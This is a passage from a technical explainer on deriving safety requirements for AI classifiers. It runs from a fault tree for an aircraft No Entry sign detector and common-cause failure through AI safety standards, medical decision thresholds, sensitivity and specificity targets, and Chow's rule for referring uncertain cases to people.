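Pai derives the limit for the No Entry sign system, introduced earlier, from a fault tree. The tree starts from a malfunction of the warning to the pilots, which may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. This is the aviation severity scale's limit for minor failures. It is lenient partly because pilots are supposed to look out for signs themselves, so counting them again as a separate protection layer would credit the same check twice. The possible causes appear further down the tree and include the cockpit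 display, the braking controller and the sign detector. An earlier analysis set the share for missed signs at 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this because a flight encounters two signs on average, so the detector's limit is 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

The neural network examines twelve images of each sign and must detect the sign in at least six. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away. At 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot takes to react, and about 20 more while it brakes. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network to examine the images.

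The system therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more of the twelve images. If the network misses it in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the number of missed images follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are missed. At p = 0.124 the sum is about 2×10⁻⁴, which is the limit. Pai specifies a miss rate of at most 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that rate the sum is 5×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. With a single image and no vote, the network could miss only 0.02% of images, so the vote allows a miss rate 500 times higher.

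Changing the number of detections needed for confirmation changes the requirement but also affects false alarms. The last column of this table assumes that the network detects a sign in 10% of images that don't contain one.

| Detections required out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image that meets the limit | False confirmations per 10,000 sequences without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2% | 43 |
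| 6 | 12.4% | 5 |
| 7 | 8.3% | 0.5 |

Requiring five detections instead of six allows a weaker network but produces eight times as many false confirmations. Pai leaves false alarms out of the derivation and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

The result also depends on the formula. According to Pai, the earlier analysis used the Poisson distribution rather than the binomial, with little justification, and allowed a miss rate of 19% with a rule of five detections. Under the binomial formula, that combination would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

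All of these figures depend on the images being independent, which they aren't. The camera takes them within about a second, and they show the same sign in the same light. If the sign is faded or the sun is behind it, the network may well miss it in all twelve.

Suppose the network detects 90% of signs in every image they appear in and always misses the other 10%. Its recall (also called sensitivity) per image is still 90%, so it meets the requirement. But the system misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Even 99.9% recall per image wouldn't be enough if the misses all fell on the same signs, because the system would then miss one sign in 1,000, five times the limit.

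Pai concedes that the independence condition isn't met, but argues that it is needed only to check a system, not to write its requirements. Developers must therefore test the finished system on real, correlated image sequences. Pai also says that the requirements meet the safety limit "by construction". This is true of the requirement that the system confirm 99.98% of signs, because that requirement restates the limit. The 90% requirement for single images is a reasonable target for the people who train the network, but it doesn't guarantee that the system meets the limit. Only a test on whole approaches to signs can show that.

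### Common-cause failure

A faded sign that causes errors in twelve images at once is an example of common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several layers or repeated decisions. Such failures can remove most of the benefit of having more than one layer. In the tank example, suppose the alarm and the automatic shutdown share a pressure sensor that fails on 1% of demands. A failed sensor disables both layers, so the tank explodes 0.005 times a year from this cause alone. That is 50 times the limit, however good the operator and the shutdown are otherwise.

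The usual allowance is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with its backup. For two identical components that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly:

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. Engineers typically use values of β between about 1% and 10% for hardware, depending on how well the design separates the components. Two components that each fail on 1% of demands would both fail on 1 in 10,000 demands if they were independent. With a β of 10%, both fail on about 1 in 930.

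The same allowance makes the limit much harder for the sign detector to meet. At a miss rate of 10% per image, if just 0.2% of image misses come from signs that the network misses in all twelve images, those signs alone account for the entire limit. A beta factor of 1% would put the system at five times the limit, and one of 10% at fifty times.

Figures for how often hardware components fail together may be far too low for AI models, because two models that learned from the same data may find the same cases hard. If two classifiers each miss 1% of hazardous cases and share half of their misses, both miss about 1 in 200 hazardous cases, so adding the second classifier only halves the miss rate. A deployer can measure the overlap by running both classifiers on the same set of hazardous cases and counting how many both miss, which is safer than using a hardware figure.

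A more ambitious approach is to make the components differ. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a system with at least three learned components. These either work from different kinds of input or use different models and training data, developed by separate teams. The paper scores the cost and difficulty of five ways to make machine learning fit the safety standards, and this one scores worst, with 11 points against 5 to 7 for the others. The scores are rough judgements, but three separate teams and datasets would be expensive.

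They find a separate safety monitor the most practical option. If the monitor is sufficiently independent and can stop the system whenever it becomes dangerous, the learned component no longer counts as safety-related, and the monitor takes on the component's safety integrity level. For example, a factory could let a neural network steer a robot arm and fit a light barrier that cuts the arm's power when anyone comes near.

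This works where a simple device can recognise the danger. It does little for the sign detector, because a monitor that could catch a missed sign would have to detect signs itself. Many AI classifiers have the same problem. Companies use them to detect tumours or abusive messages because no simple rule can do so reliably.

### Whether software can have a failure rate

Safety engineers disagree about whether to give software a failure probability. Hardware wears out and breaks at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate. A conventional program doesn't wear out, but a mistake in it causes the same failure every time the same conditions occur, until someone corrects the mistake.

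Conventional standards therefore require careful development instead of a number. DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, deliberately avoids failure probabilities. Developers work to an assurance level, and the worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous their reviews and tests have to be. Fault trees for aircraft normally exclude software errors. IEC 61508 combines both approaches by requiring a safety function to meet its failure probability and each device in it to have a rating for design quality. The lowest of these ratings caps the level of the whole function.

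This combination encourages circular reasoning, in which a developer follows the process for SIL 3 and concludes that the product fails as rarely as SIL 3 requires. The safety consultant Felix Redmill warned about such misuse, and about standards that define the levels differently, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse, and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000). Another common mistake is to assign a level to a part in isolation, such as "this software is SIL 2". The level depends on which failures are dangerous, and that depends on what the software protects against. For the same reason, an AI model can't be "SIL 2" or "safe at 99%" in general.

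Machine learning makes the reliance on process harder to defend. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that a learned component can give wrong outputs even if its developers did everything correctly, because it generalises from a limited set of examples. Engineers also can't trace a wrong answer to a faulty line of code and fix it. They can retrain the model, but retraining may affect anything, so they have to validate the whole system again.

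Pai argues for assigning failure probabilities to learned components. A trained network that no longer learns is as repeatable as any other program, but the inputs it receives vary at random. Its failure probability is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. If a sign detector always fails in heavy snow, and only in heavy snow, and 1% of approaches to signs are in heavy snow, its failure probability is 1%, even though each failure is predictable.

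In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a working group with members from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other companies gives a different reason for treating learned components separately (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). The group calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and conventional software essentially deterministic. This seems to contradict Pai, but the two accounts may describe different stages. Chance affects which examples a model learns from, and therefore which model the developers get, but the trained model always gives the same answer for the same image.

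The snow example also shows the weakness of such numbers, which change with the operating conditions. The same software has a failure probability of 10% at an airport where 10% of approaches take place in heavy snow. Pai accepts that the probability holds only while the mix of inputs stays stable, and that developers must therefore describe the intended operating conditions carefully. Conventional software has this dependence too, but its developers can aim to remove every known error. Nobody expects a neural network to be free of errors, so a deployer needs some estimate of how many are left. A failure probability seems the right form for that estimate, provided it comes with the conditions it applies to.

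One existing specification already supplies numbers that might suit learned components. IEC TS 62998-1 covers sensors that protect people from machinery, which also have outputs that vary with their surroundings. Morikawa and Matsubara propose using its formula for machine learning:

required share of safe outputs > 1 − (allowed dangerous failures per hour ÷ demands per hour)

For SIL 3, the specification's figure is 1 − 2.5×10⁻⁸, or at most one dangerous output in 40 million. This is consistent with the upper limit for SIL 3, 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, if the system receives four demands an hour.

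The paper applies this to a network that estimates distances and assumes that its errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Under that assumption, the safe range has to extend about 5.6 standard deviations either side of the mean. A few thousand measurements can confirm the middle of the curve but provide almost no evidence about such rare errors. If the network completely misreads one scene in a million, it produces 40 times as many dangerous outputs as SIL 3 allows, and the bell curve does not predict these failures.

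A long record of safe use can also support a claim about failures, and many standards accept this evidence as "proven in use". IEC 61508 requires a long operating history, such as a year or more, with exactly the same software and hardware. Retraining the model would restart the count, so this route is impractical for most AI products that developers update every few months.

### The state of the standards

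As of December 2026, the main standards for AI in safety functions are incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It describes methods and risk factors but, as a technical report, doesn't set requirements. A series of specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow. The comment period on a draft of its third part, which contains examples of application, closed in April 2026.

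The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the edition's expected date. The new edition, like TR 5469, sorts AI into software technology classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods for class III. One draft from BSI, the British standards body, applies IEC 61508 to class I, and to class II in combination with TS 22440. BSI's draft of the software part also lists class III, so the drafts differ on which classes the standard covers.

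For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends two existing safety standards to AI: ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but perform too poorly to be safe. Most neural network errors fall into the second category, since a missed pedestrian usually involves no broken part. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle and argue, with evidence, that the component meets them. The document doesn't set a universal error rate, so each manufacturer has to derive its own.

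In aviation, a joint committee has been working since 2019 on machine learning guidelines designated ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. For now, EASA is keeping AI out of the most critical functions; Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and ruling out systems that keep learning during safety-related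 use. EASA is developing guidance faster than rules. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on operations with no person present.

The evidence EASA asks for also depends on the other safeguards around an AI tool. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that a tool may not need formal qualification if its users fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on the outputs in safety-related work without such checks, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. The agency warns that just having a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and asks whether that person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

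## From the limit to required sensitivity and specificity

Once a classifier has its share of the harm limit, the deployer can calculate the highest miss rate allowed, which sets the minimum sensitivity. A system that flags every case would meet that requirement, so the deployer also needs a minimum specificity. Medical researchers have long derived the two figures together, because a false alarm in medicine can mean surgery on a healthy person.

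### The treatment threshold

The derivation starts with a single patient who may or may not be ill. Treatment brings a benefit B if the patient is ill and does harm H if the patient is healthy. If p is the probability of illness, the expected gain from treatment is:

p × B − (1 − p) × H

The gain is zero when p equals the treatment threshold, p*, which the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived in 1975:

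p* = H ÷ (H + B)

Above this probability, treatment does more good than harm on average. Only the ratio of H to B matters, so they can be measured in any shared unit. If treating an ill patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Surgeons who use the 10% threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, accept this ratio.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a test that may do some harm T of its own. The doctor now has three options: do nothing, treat at once, or test and treat only if the result is positive. Two thresholds separate them:

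testing threshold = (false positive rate × H + T) ÷ (false positive rate × H + sensitivity × B)

test-treatment threshold = (specificity × H − T) ÷ (specificity × H + miss rate × B)

With the same nine-to-one ratio and a harmless test that has 90% sensitivity and specificity, the thresholds are 1.2% and 50% probability of disease. Below 1.2%, treating the false positives would do more harm than treating the true positives would do good, so the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above 50%, missing cases would do more harm than the test would prevent by sparing healthy patients treatment, so the doctor should treat everyone without testing. If the test does a tenth as much harm as an unnecessary treatment, the range in which it is useful narrows to between 2.4% and 44%.

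*Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) adds the risk that treatment fails to the calculation. In the simplest case, a treatment that works half the time has half the expected benefit, which raises the 10% threshold to 18%. The effect is the same if staff ignore half of a classifier's correct flags.

### A minimum ratio of catches to false alarms

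Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2016), in *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, apply this reasoning to everyone who takes a test. Per person tested, the total benefit is base rate × sensitivity × B, and the total harm is (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × H. The benefit exceeds the harm if:

sensitivity ÷ false positive rate > (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate × r

Here r is the cost-benefit ratio, H ÷ B. A test meets this requirement exactly when its precision exceeds p*, which is usually much harder for rare conditions.

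Kerr (2021), in *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research*, works through the same three cancer examples.

| Use of the test | Base rate | False alarms accepted per case found | Required ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing stage 1 colon cancer patients for chemotherapy | 10% | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Choosing women for extra mammograms between screenings | 0.15% | 250 | 2.66 |
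| Choosing women for ovarian surgery | 0.025% | 9 | 444 |
| The same, with an ultrasound scan before surgery | 0.025% | 9 | 10.6 |

In the colon cancer example, the ratio r comes from existing practice. Stage 1 patients don't normally get chemotherapy, and the cancer returns within a year in 10% of them. Stage 3 patients do get it, and their risk without it is 30%. Doctors evidently think chemotherapy is worthwhile at a 30% risk, so p* is at most 30% and r is at most 0.43. Multiplying 0.43 by 9, the odds against recurrence, gives a required ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate of 3.9. Since sensitivity can't exceed 100%, a marker with a false positive rate above 26% can't reach that ratio. If doctors would treat at a 20% risk, the required ratio drops to 2.25.

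The mammogram example has a far lower base rate but an easier target, because an unnecessary mammogram does little harm. Kerr supposes that a panel accepts 500 extra mammograms, two each for 250 women, to find one cancer. With a false positive rate of 5%, the marker then needs a sensitivity of only 13%.

Ovarian cancer is rare, and a positive test can lead to surgery. If every positive result led to surgery, a marker that finds 80% of cancers could have a false positive rate of at most 0.18%. Adding an ultrasound scan before surgery raises that limit to 7.5%. Among 100,000 women, 25 have the cancer. With that limit, the marker flags 20 of them and about 7,500 healthy women. The scan then confirms 15 of the cancers but wrongly identifies about 135 healthy women as having cancer, or nine for each cancer confirmed.

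Kerr calls the independence of the two tests a "big assumption". A harmless cyst might trigger both. If the scan wrongly confirmed 3.6% of the healthy women whom the marker flags, instead of 1.8%, surgeons would perform 18 unnecessary operations per cancer.

*Autoantibodies, antigen-autoantibody complexes and antigens complement CA125 for early detection*, by another team, starts from almost the same rule, at most ten operations per cancer found, but reaches a stricter requirement. It aims for a precision of 20% to leave a margin above the 10% minimum, and assumes that one woman in 2,500 develops the cancer each year and that ultrasound cuts false positives tenfold. The blood test can then have a false positive rate of at most 2%, compared with Kerr's 7.5%. The difference comes mostly from the safety margin and the assumption of a less effective scan.

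### Asking people for the ratio

Few people can say directly how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, which is the ratio r. Kerr suggests two easier questions: how many healthy people they would be willing to investigate to find one case, and the lowest risk at which they would want an investigation. An answer of 250 to the first question gives r = 1/250, and an answer of 0.5% to the second gives r ≈ 1/199.

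In *Planning clinically relevant biomarker validation studies using the "number needed to treat" concept*, Day (2016) asks doctors to imagine a clinic list on which exactly one patient will benefit from treatment. The doctor has to treat everyone or no one. Most would comfortably treat everyone on a short list and no one on a long list, but either choice feels wrong within some range between them, such as 8 to 16 patients. A useful test splits patients into two groups, one with fewer patients than that range for each one who would benefit, and the other with more.

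Day used the method with a team studying a lymphoma of the skin that progresses rapidly in about 15% of early-stage patients. The lead investigator wanted at least one in two patients with a positive result to need aggressive treatment, and at most one in 30 with a negative result. If f out of 1,000 patients test positive, then:

f ÷ 2 + (1,000 − f) ÷ 30 = 150

This gives f = 250. The test must therefore flag 125 of the 150 patients whose disease will progress and no more than 125 of the other 850, for a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 85.3%.

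Concrete numbers can also show that a requirement makes no sense. One researcher told Day that a precision of 15% would be enough, with 70% of negative results correct. One in 6.7 flagged patients would then need treatment, compared with one in 3.3 unflagged patients, so the test would flag the patients less likely to need it. Another researcher asked for 30% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which a test could achieve by flagging 30% of patients at random.

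The definition of a case also matters. Day discusses a test to decide which patients with endometrial cancer should see a specialist surgeon. The surgeon may find that the cancer has spread, but sometimes this doesn't change the treatment, or changes it without helping the patient. Only patients who benefit should count as cases. This makes the base rate lower and harder to estimate, but Day thinks a rough estimate of it is better than an accurate estimate of a rate that includes patients who don't benefit.

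People will still give different ratios, but a deployer often doesn't need an exact one. If the panel in the mammogram example accepted 100 women per cancer instead of 250, the required sensitivity would be 33%. If the panel accepted 500, the required sensitivity would be 7%. A marker with a sensitivity of 50% passes at all three ratios, so the panel wouldn't need to settle the disagreement.

### Net benefit and decision curves

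Pepe and colleagues' condition shows whether a classifier is better than flagging nobody. To compare classifiers with each other, researchers use net benefit, which subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting them by the odds at the threshold:

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × p* ÷ (1 − p*)

Here n is the number of cases. At the 10% threshold, nine false positives cancel out one true positive. ADNEX found 414 cancers among 894 women, with 164 false positives, so its net benefit is (414 − 164 ÷ 9) ÷ 894, or 44.3 per 100 women. Operating on everyone would have a net benefit of 42.8 per 100. Compared with that, using the model is as good as finding 1.4 more cancers per 100 women with no extra unnecessary surgery.

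A decision curve, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, usually with lines for flagging everyone and flagging nobody. Clinicians who disagree about the threshold for ADNEX can compare models across the range they consider reasonable, from 5% to 40%. If one model has the highest net benefit throughout that range, they can choose it without agreeing on a threshold.

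A more common way to compare models is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* points out that this measure can't account for how much people value a true positive compared with a false positive.

Because net benefit is an average, a classifier can score well on it and still exceed the harm limit. If those responsible consider a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, Classifier B has a higher net benefit than Classifier A, even though B causes ten times as much harm as the limit allows.

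A deployer can avoid this by excluding every system that exceeds the ceiling, then choosing the remaining system with the highest net benefit. If all the remaining systems have a negative net benefit, the ceiling contradicts the stated trade-off, and those responsible have to change the ceiling or the trade-off, or leave the task to people.

Pepe and colleagues also assume that costs and benefits are fairly uniform. In practice they vary, since a missed tumour may kill one patient and never trouble another. Average costs and benefits still give the right total if errors are spread evenly across cases, but not if the classifier makes more mistakes on the cases with the most at stake.

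Suppose that an uncaught miss leads to harm 55% of the time in a tenth of hazardous cases and 5% of the time in the rest. The average is still 10%. But if all of Classifier A's 100 misses fall in the dangerous tenth, it causes 27.5 harms a year instead of five, even though its overall sensitivity is the same. The deployer should therefore set a separate minimum sensitivity for the most dangerous cases. If the system gives a probability, it is also easier to handle differences in what patients want, because each patient can use a different threshold.

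### Starting from a ceiling

Sometimes the limit applies to the people whom a test clears. A hospital might require that no more than 1% of patients with a negative result are ill, which is a ceiling on the false omission rate. Take 1,000 patients with a base rate of 10% and a test with a specificity of 50%. Of the 900 healthy patients, 450 get a negative result. To keep misses at 1% of all negative results, the test can miss at most 4.5 of the 100 ill patients, so it needs a sensitivity of about 95.5%. In general, for a limit L:

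allowed miss rate = L ÷ (1 − L) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate × specificity

The required sensitivity varies a lot with the base rate.

| Base rate | Required sensitivity at 50% specificity | Required sensitivity at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75.3% | 55.5% |
| 5% | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| 10% | 95.5% | 91.8% |
| 20% | 98.0% | 96.4% |

At a base rate of 1%, a coin flip would meet the limit, because only 1% of all patients are ill. A deployer who uses a sensitivity target from a low-risk setting in a high-risk one will therefore clear too many ill people.

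When the limit applies to the risk for each cleared patient, a test with better specificity is allowed to miss more cases. At a base rate of 10% and a limit of 1%, raising specificity from 50% to 90% increases the misses allowed per 1,000 patients from 4.5 to 8.2, because more patients are cleared. Someone who cares about the total number of misses should cap that total instead. The limit for Classifier A is a cap of this kind, so its required sensitivity is 99% whatever the specificity.

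A cap on reviewers' workload can then set the minimum specificity. Suppose reviewers have 5,000 hours a year for flagged cases and need ten minutes for each, so they can handle 30,000. A classifier with 99% sensitivity correctly flags 9,900 of the 10,000 hazardous cases, so reviewers can handle at most 20,100 false alarms from the 990,000 safe ones. The required specificity is therefore about 98%. With Classifier A's specificity of 95%, reviewing the flagged cases would take almost twice as many hours as the reviewers have.

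### Minimally acceptable criteria

Korevaar and colleagues call such a pair of figures "minimally acceptable criteria" and recommend setting them before a study begins. Researchers first describe how doctors currently manage the condition and where the new test would fit. They estimate the base rate and trace what happens to patients after each result. Then they decide how many misses and how many false alarms per 100 patients would be acceptable, and convert these numbers into a minimum sensitivity and specificity.

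In the sore-throat example, at least 60 in 100 children were getting antibiotics, although only about 35 had a streptococcal infection. A missed infection could spread and lead to complications such as rheumatic fever, while a false alarm meant side effects and more antibiotic resistance. The team capped prescriptions at 40 per 100 children, which led to a required specificity of 85%.

That figure depends heavily on the base rate. If 25 in 100 children were infected, a specificity of 75% would be enough, but if 45 were, it would have to be about 97%. The required specificity rises because the cap counts correct prescriptions as well as unnecessary ones, so more infections leave less room for false positives. The cap ought to rise when more children need prescriptions. A deployer who limits the total number of flags will have the same problem whenever hazardous cases become more common, and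 can avoid it by limiting only false alarms.

Korevaar and colleagues also criticise Pepe and colleagues' condition for accepting tests with very low sensitivity. With ultrasound as a second step, a marker that finds 5% of ovarian cancers and flags 0.4% of healthy women would pass. It does more good than harm, but a negative result would not rule out cancer. Separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity prevent this. The two minimums can be very different. A test that decides who needs further tests could be useful with 99.9% sensitivity and only 30% specificity.

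The choice of method depends on what the test is for, according to Lord, St John and colleagues in *Setting clinical performance specifications to develop and evaluate biomarkers for clinical use*. For a test meant to find additional cases, they recommend setting an acceptable trade-off between false and true positives. For a test that rules out disease and spares people further investigation, they recommend a limit on the risk of missing the disease. A test that replaces another to save money or effort should be at least as accurate as the old one.

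The same division works well for AI. A classifier that gives radiologists a second opinion mainly needs to be worth their time, but one that clears scans nobody else will read needs a limit on how often it causes harm.

### Limits in actual use

Emergency doctors have argued for decades about how many heart attacks they may miss among patients with chest pain. Alley and Mahler (2015) describe two influential answers, which give similar figures for different quantities. Pope and colleagues reported a miss rate of 2% to 4% among patients who had a heart attack or unstable angina, and thought it would be difficult to do better. Kline and colleagues derived a limit of 2% on the risk that remains for a patient whom the doctor sends home. They based it on the testing threshold, the risk below which further tests do more harm than good.

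Many clinicians want a much lower figure. In one survey of 509 clinicians, 47% would be comfortable only with a rate of 0.01% to 0.1%, and 29% chose 1% to 2%, the range that the American College of Emergency Physicians recommends. Actual practice seems closer to the College's range. NEJM Journal Watch reports that before Swedish hospitals adopted a more sensitive blood test, 0.9% of patients sent straight home with unexplained chest pain had a major cardiac event within 30 days.

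A stricter limit isn't always safer. In *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022) warn that a very low limit leads to unnecessary admissions, which expose patients to hospital infections, falls and needless procedures. Reducing the false omission limit from 1% to 0.1%, at a base rate of 10% and a specificity of 50%, raises the required sensitivity from 95.5% to 99.5%. An existing test can usually reach that sensitivity only by flagging many more healthy people.

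The 3% limit for clots in the lung comes from an older test, the pulmonary angiogram, which is an X-ray of the lung's arteries. Korevaar and colleagues explain that about 3% of patients had a clot within three months of a normal angiogram. Doctors had accepted that risk, so they accepted it from simpler methods too.

Trauma services set limits on both errors. The American College of Surgeons has long treated under-triage of up to 5% as acceptable, along with over-triage of roughly 25% to 35%. Under-triage means a severely injured patient doesn't get the full trauma response. Some services calculate it as a share of severely injured patients, others as a share of patients who didn't get the full response. If 100 of 1,000 patients are severely injured and 700 don't get the full response, a 5% limit allows five missed patients by the first definition and 35 by the second.

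The World Health Organization (WHO) used modelling to set its targets for new tuberculosis tests. Laboratory tests are accurate, but many patients never get one or drop out before the result arrives. A less accurate test at a local clinic can find more cases if it reaches more people. For example, a test with 75% sensitivity that reaches 80 of 100 patients with tuberculosis finds 60 cases, while one with 90% sensitivity that reaches only 60 of the 100 finds 54.

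For WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis diagnosis and detection of drug resistance* (2024), modellers estimated the lowest sensitivity at which each type of test would find as many cases as current practice does in three countries. Some of these tests use sputum, which patients have to cough up, and others use samples such as urine.

| Type of test | India | South Africa | Kenya | WHO's minimum |
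|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputum, basic laboratory | 82% | 91% | 80% | 90% |
| Sputum, clinic with a portable device | 77% | 86% | 79% | 85% |
| Sputum, no equipment | 74% | 78% | 71% | 75% |
| Other sample, basic laboratory | 77% | 75% | 66% | 80% |
| Other sample, clinic with a portable device | 71% | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| Other sample, no equipment | 70% | 65% | 59% | 65% |

WHO's final minimums also reflect consultation with experts and the public, and four of the six are below the highest estimate. According to the model, an equipment-free sputum test that only just met the 75% minimum would find fewer cases than current practice in South Africa. In *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings*, Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues (2025) give this minimum as 80%, which would avoid the problem. They say the group adjusted the modelled figures to make them easier to understand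 and "aspirational yet realistic".

The experts required a specificity above 98% for all six types and chose that threshold without modelling it. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, a test with 65% sensitivity and 98% specificity has a precision of 78%.

Screening people who haven't sought care is harder because far fewer of them are ill. *Diagnostic accuracy of active pulmonary tuberculosis screening during detention admission* (Pape, Gulma and colleagues, 2024) reports that WHO's 2014 criteria for screening tests were 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. At a base rate of 10%, a test that just meets these criteria produces three false alarms for each case it finds. At 0.5%, the level at which WHO now recommends screening whole communities, it produces 66. Each false alarm needs a more expensive follow-up test.

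WHO therefore gave specificity more weight when it revised the criteria in August 2025. *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* defines three types of test, including one with moderate sensitivity but high specificity for places that existing tools can't reach. The profiles also apply to AI that reads chest X-rays, which WHO (2025) names among recent advances in screening.

Even a single product may need different settings in different places. Bentley and colleagues note that manufacturers usually set one threshold worldwide. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised the threshold for a positive result on one tuberculosis blood test from six spots to eight, accepting more missed infections for fewer false alarms in a country where the infection is uncommon.

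The FDA has also applied minimum figures to AI. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to diagnose an eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The system looks for more than mild diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes). The endpoints of its main trial were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%, and the system achieved 87.2% and 90.7% respectively.

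However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. Korevaar and colleagues want the whole interval to lie above the minimum, so by that standard IDx-DR would have failed on sensitivity, as the best sore-throat rule did.

About 24% of the trial's participants had the condition. At that base rate, if a system only just met both endpoints, about one in 18 of the people it cleared would have the condition. That rate would be alarming in a test for heart attacks, but retinopathy usually develops slowly, and the system tells people with a negative result to come back in a year. For someone who would otherwise have had no eye examination, even a test that misses 15% of cases is a large improvement.

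## Deciding which cases the system should leave to people

A classifier that makes too many errors overall may still be accurate enough on easier cases. If it passes the rest to people, the two together can meet a harm limit that the classifier alone would exceed. The deployer has to decide how low the classifier's confidence must be before it passes a case on, and check that people do better than the classifier on those cases.

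### Chow's rule

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow derived the best rule for a system that can abstain. The system should refer a case to a person whenever its chance of error is greater than the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error. Above that point, deciding the case costs more on average than referring it. If a referral costs £5 and an error costs £500, the system should refer every case on which it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong.

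With two possible answers, the rule produces two thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2. The system answers yes if the probability of the condition is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. When a miss costs more than a false alarm, the thresholds are no longer symmetrical:

clear the case if probability < cost of referral ÷ cost of a miss

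flag the case if probability > 1 − (cost of referral ÷ cost of a false alarm)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and a referral is a fifth as bad as a false alarm, the system clears cases with less than a 2% probability of being positive, flags those above 80% and refers the rest to people.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and the cost of a referral has to include those mistakes. If reviewers in the £5 example get 1% of the referred cases wrong, each referral costs £5 for their time plus £5 in expected errors. The system should then refer a case only if its own chance of error is above 2%.

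Many deployers have a limit on errors but no agreed figure for the loss each error causes. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the same kind of rule is best whether the aim is to minimise total loss, to decide as many cases as possible within an error limit, or to make as few errors as possible while deciding a fixed share of cases. The best system ranks cases by their chance of error and abstains on those above a threshold, and only the position of the threshold depends on the aim.

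An error limit applies to the average chance of error across the cases the system decides, so the threshold for leaving a case to a person is usually higher than the limit. Suppose 900 cases each have a 0.1% chance of error and 100 have a 2% chance. The average is 0.29%, so a system with a limit of 0.5% can decide them all, although 100 people face four times the limit. A deployer who wants to protect each person also has to cap the chance of error in individual cases.

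All of this depends on the system's probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. It proposes using separate thresholds for different categories.

### The curve of error against coverage

As a system abstains on more cases, its error rate on the rest normally falls. A risk-coverage curve plots this error rate against coverage, the share of cases the system decides. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) reports several points on the curve for a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The network is old, but the shape of its curve is typical. The last column of the table below follows from the paper's figures.

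| Error limit for decided images | Coverage | Measured error among decided images | Errors avoided per 100 extra referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.5% | – |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 44 |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 37 |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 22 |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 9 |

Early referrals remove many more errors than later ones. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's explanation, which is that the next cases referred are always those right at the threshold. If the threshold is a 20% chance of error, referring 100 more cases removes about 20 errors, but at a threshold of 1% it removes only about one. A very strict harm limit can therefore require a great deal of human work for each error it prevents.

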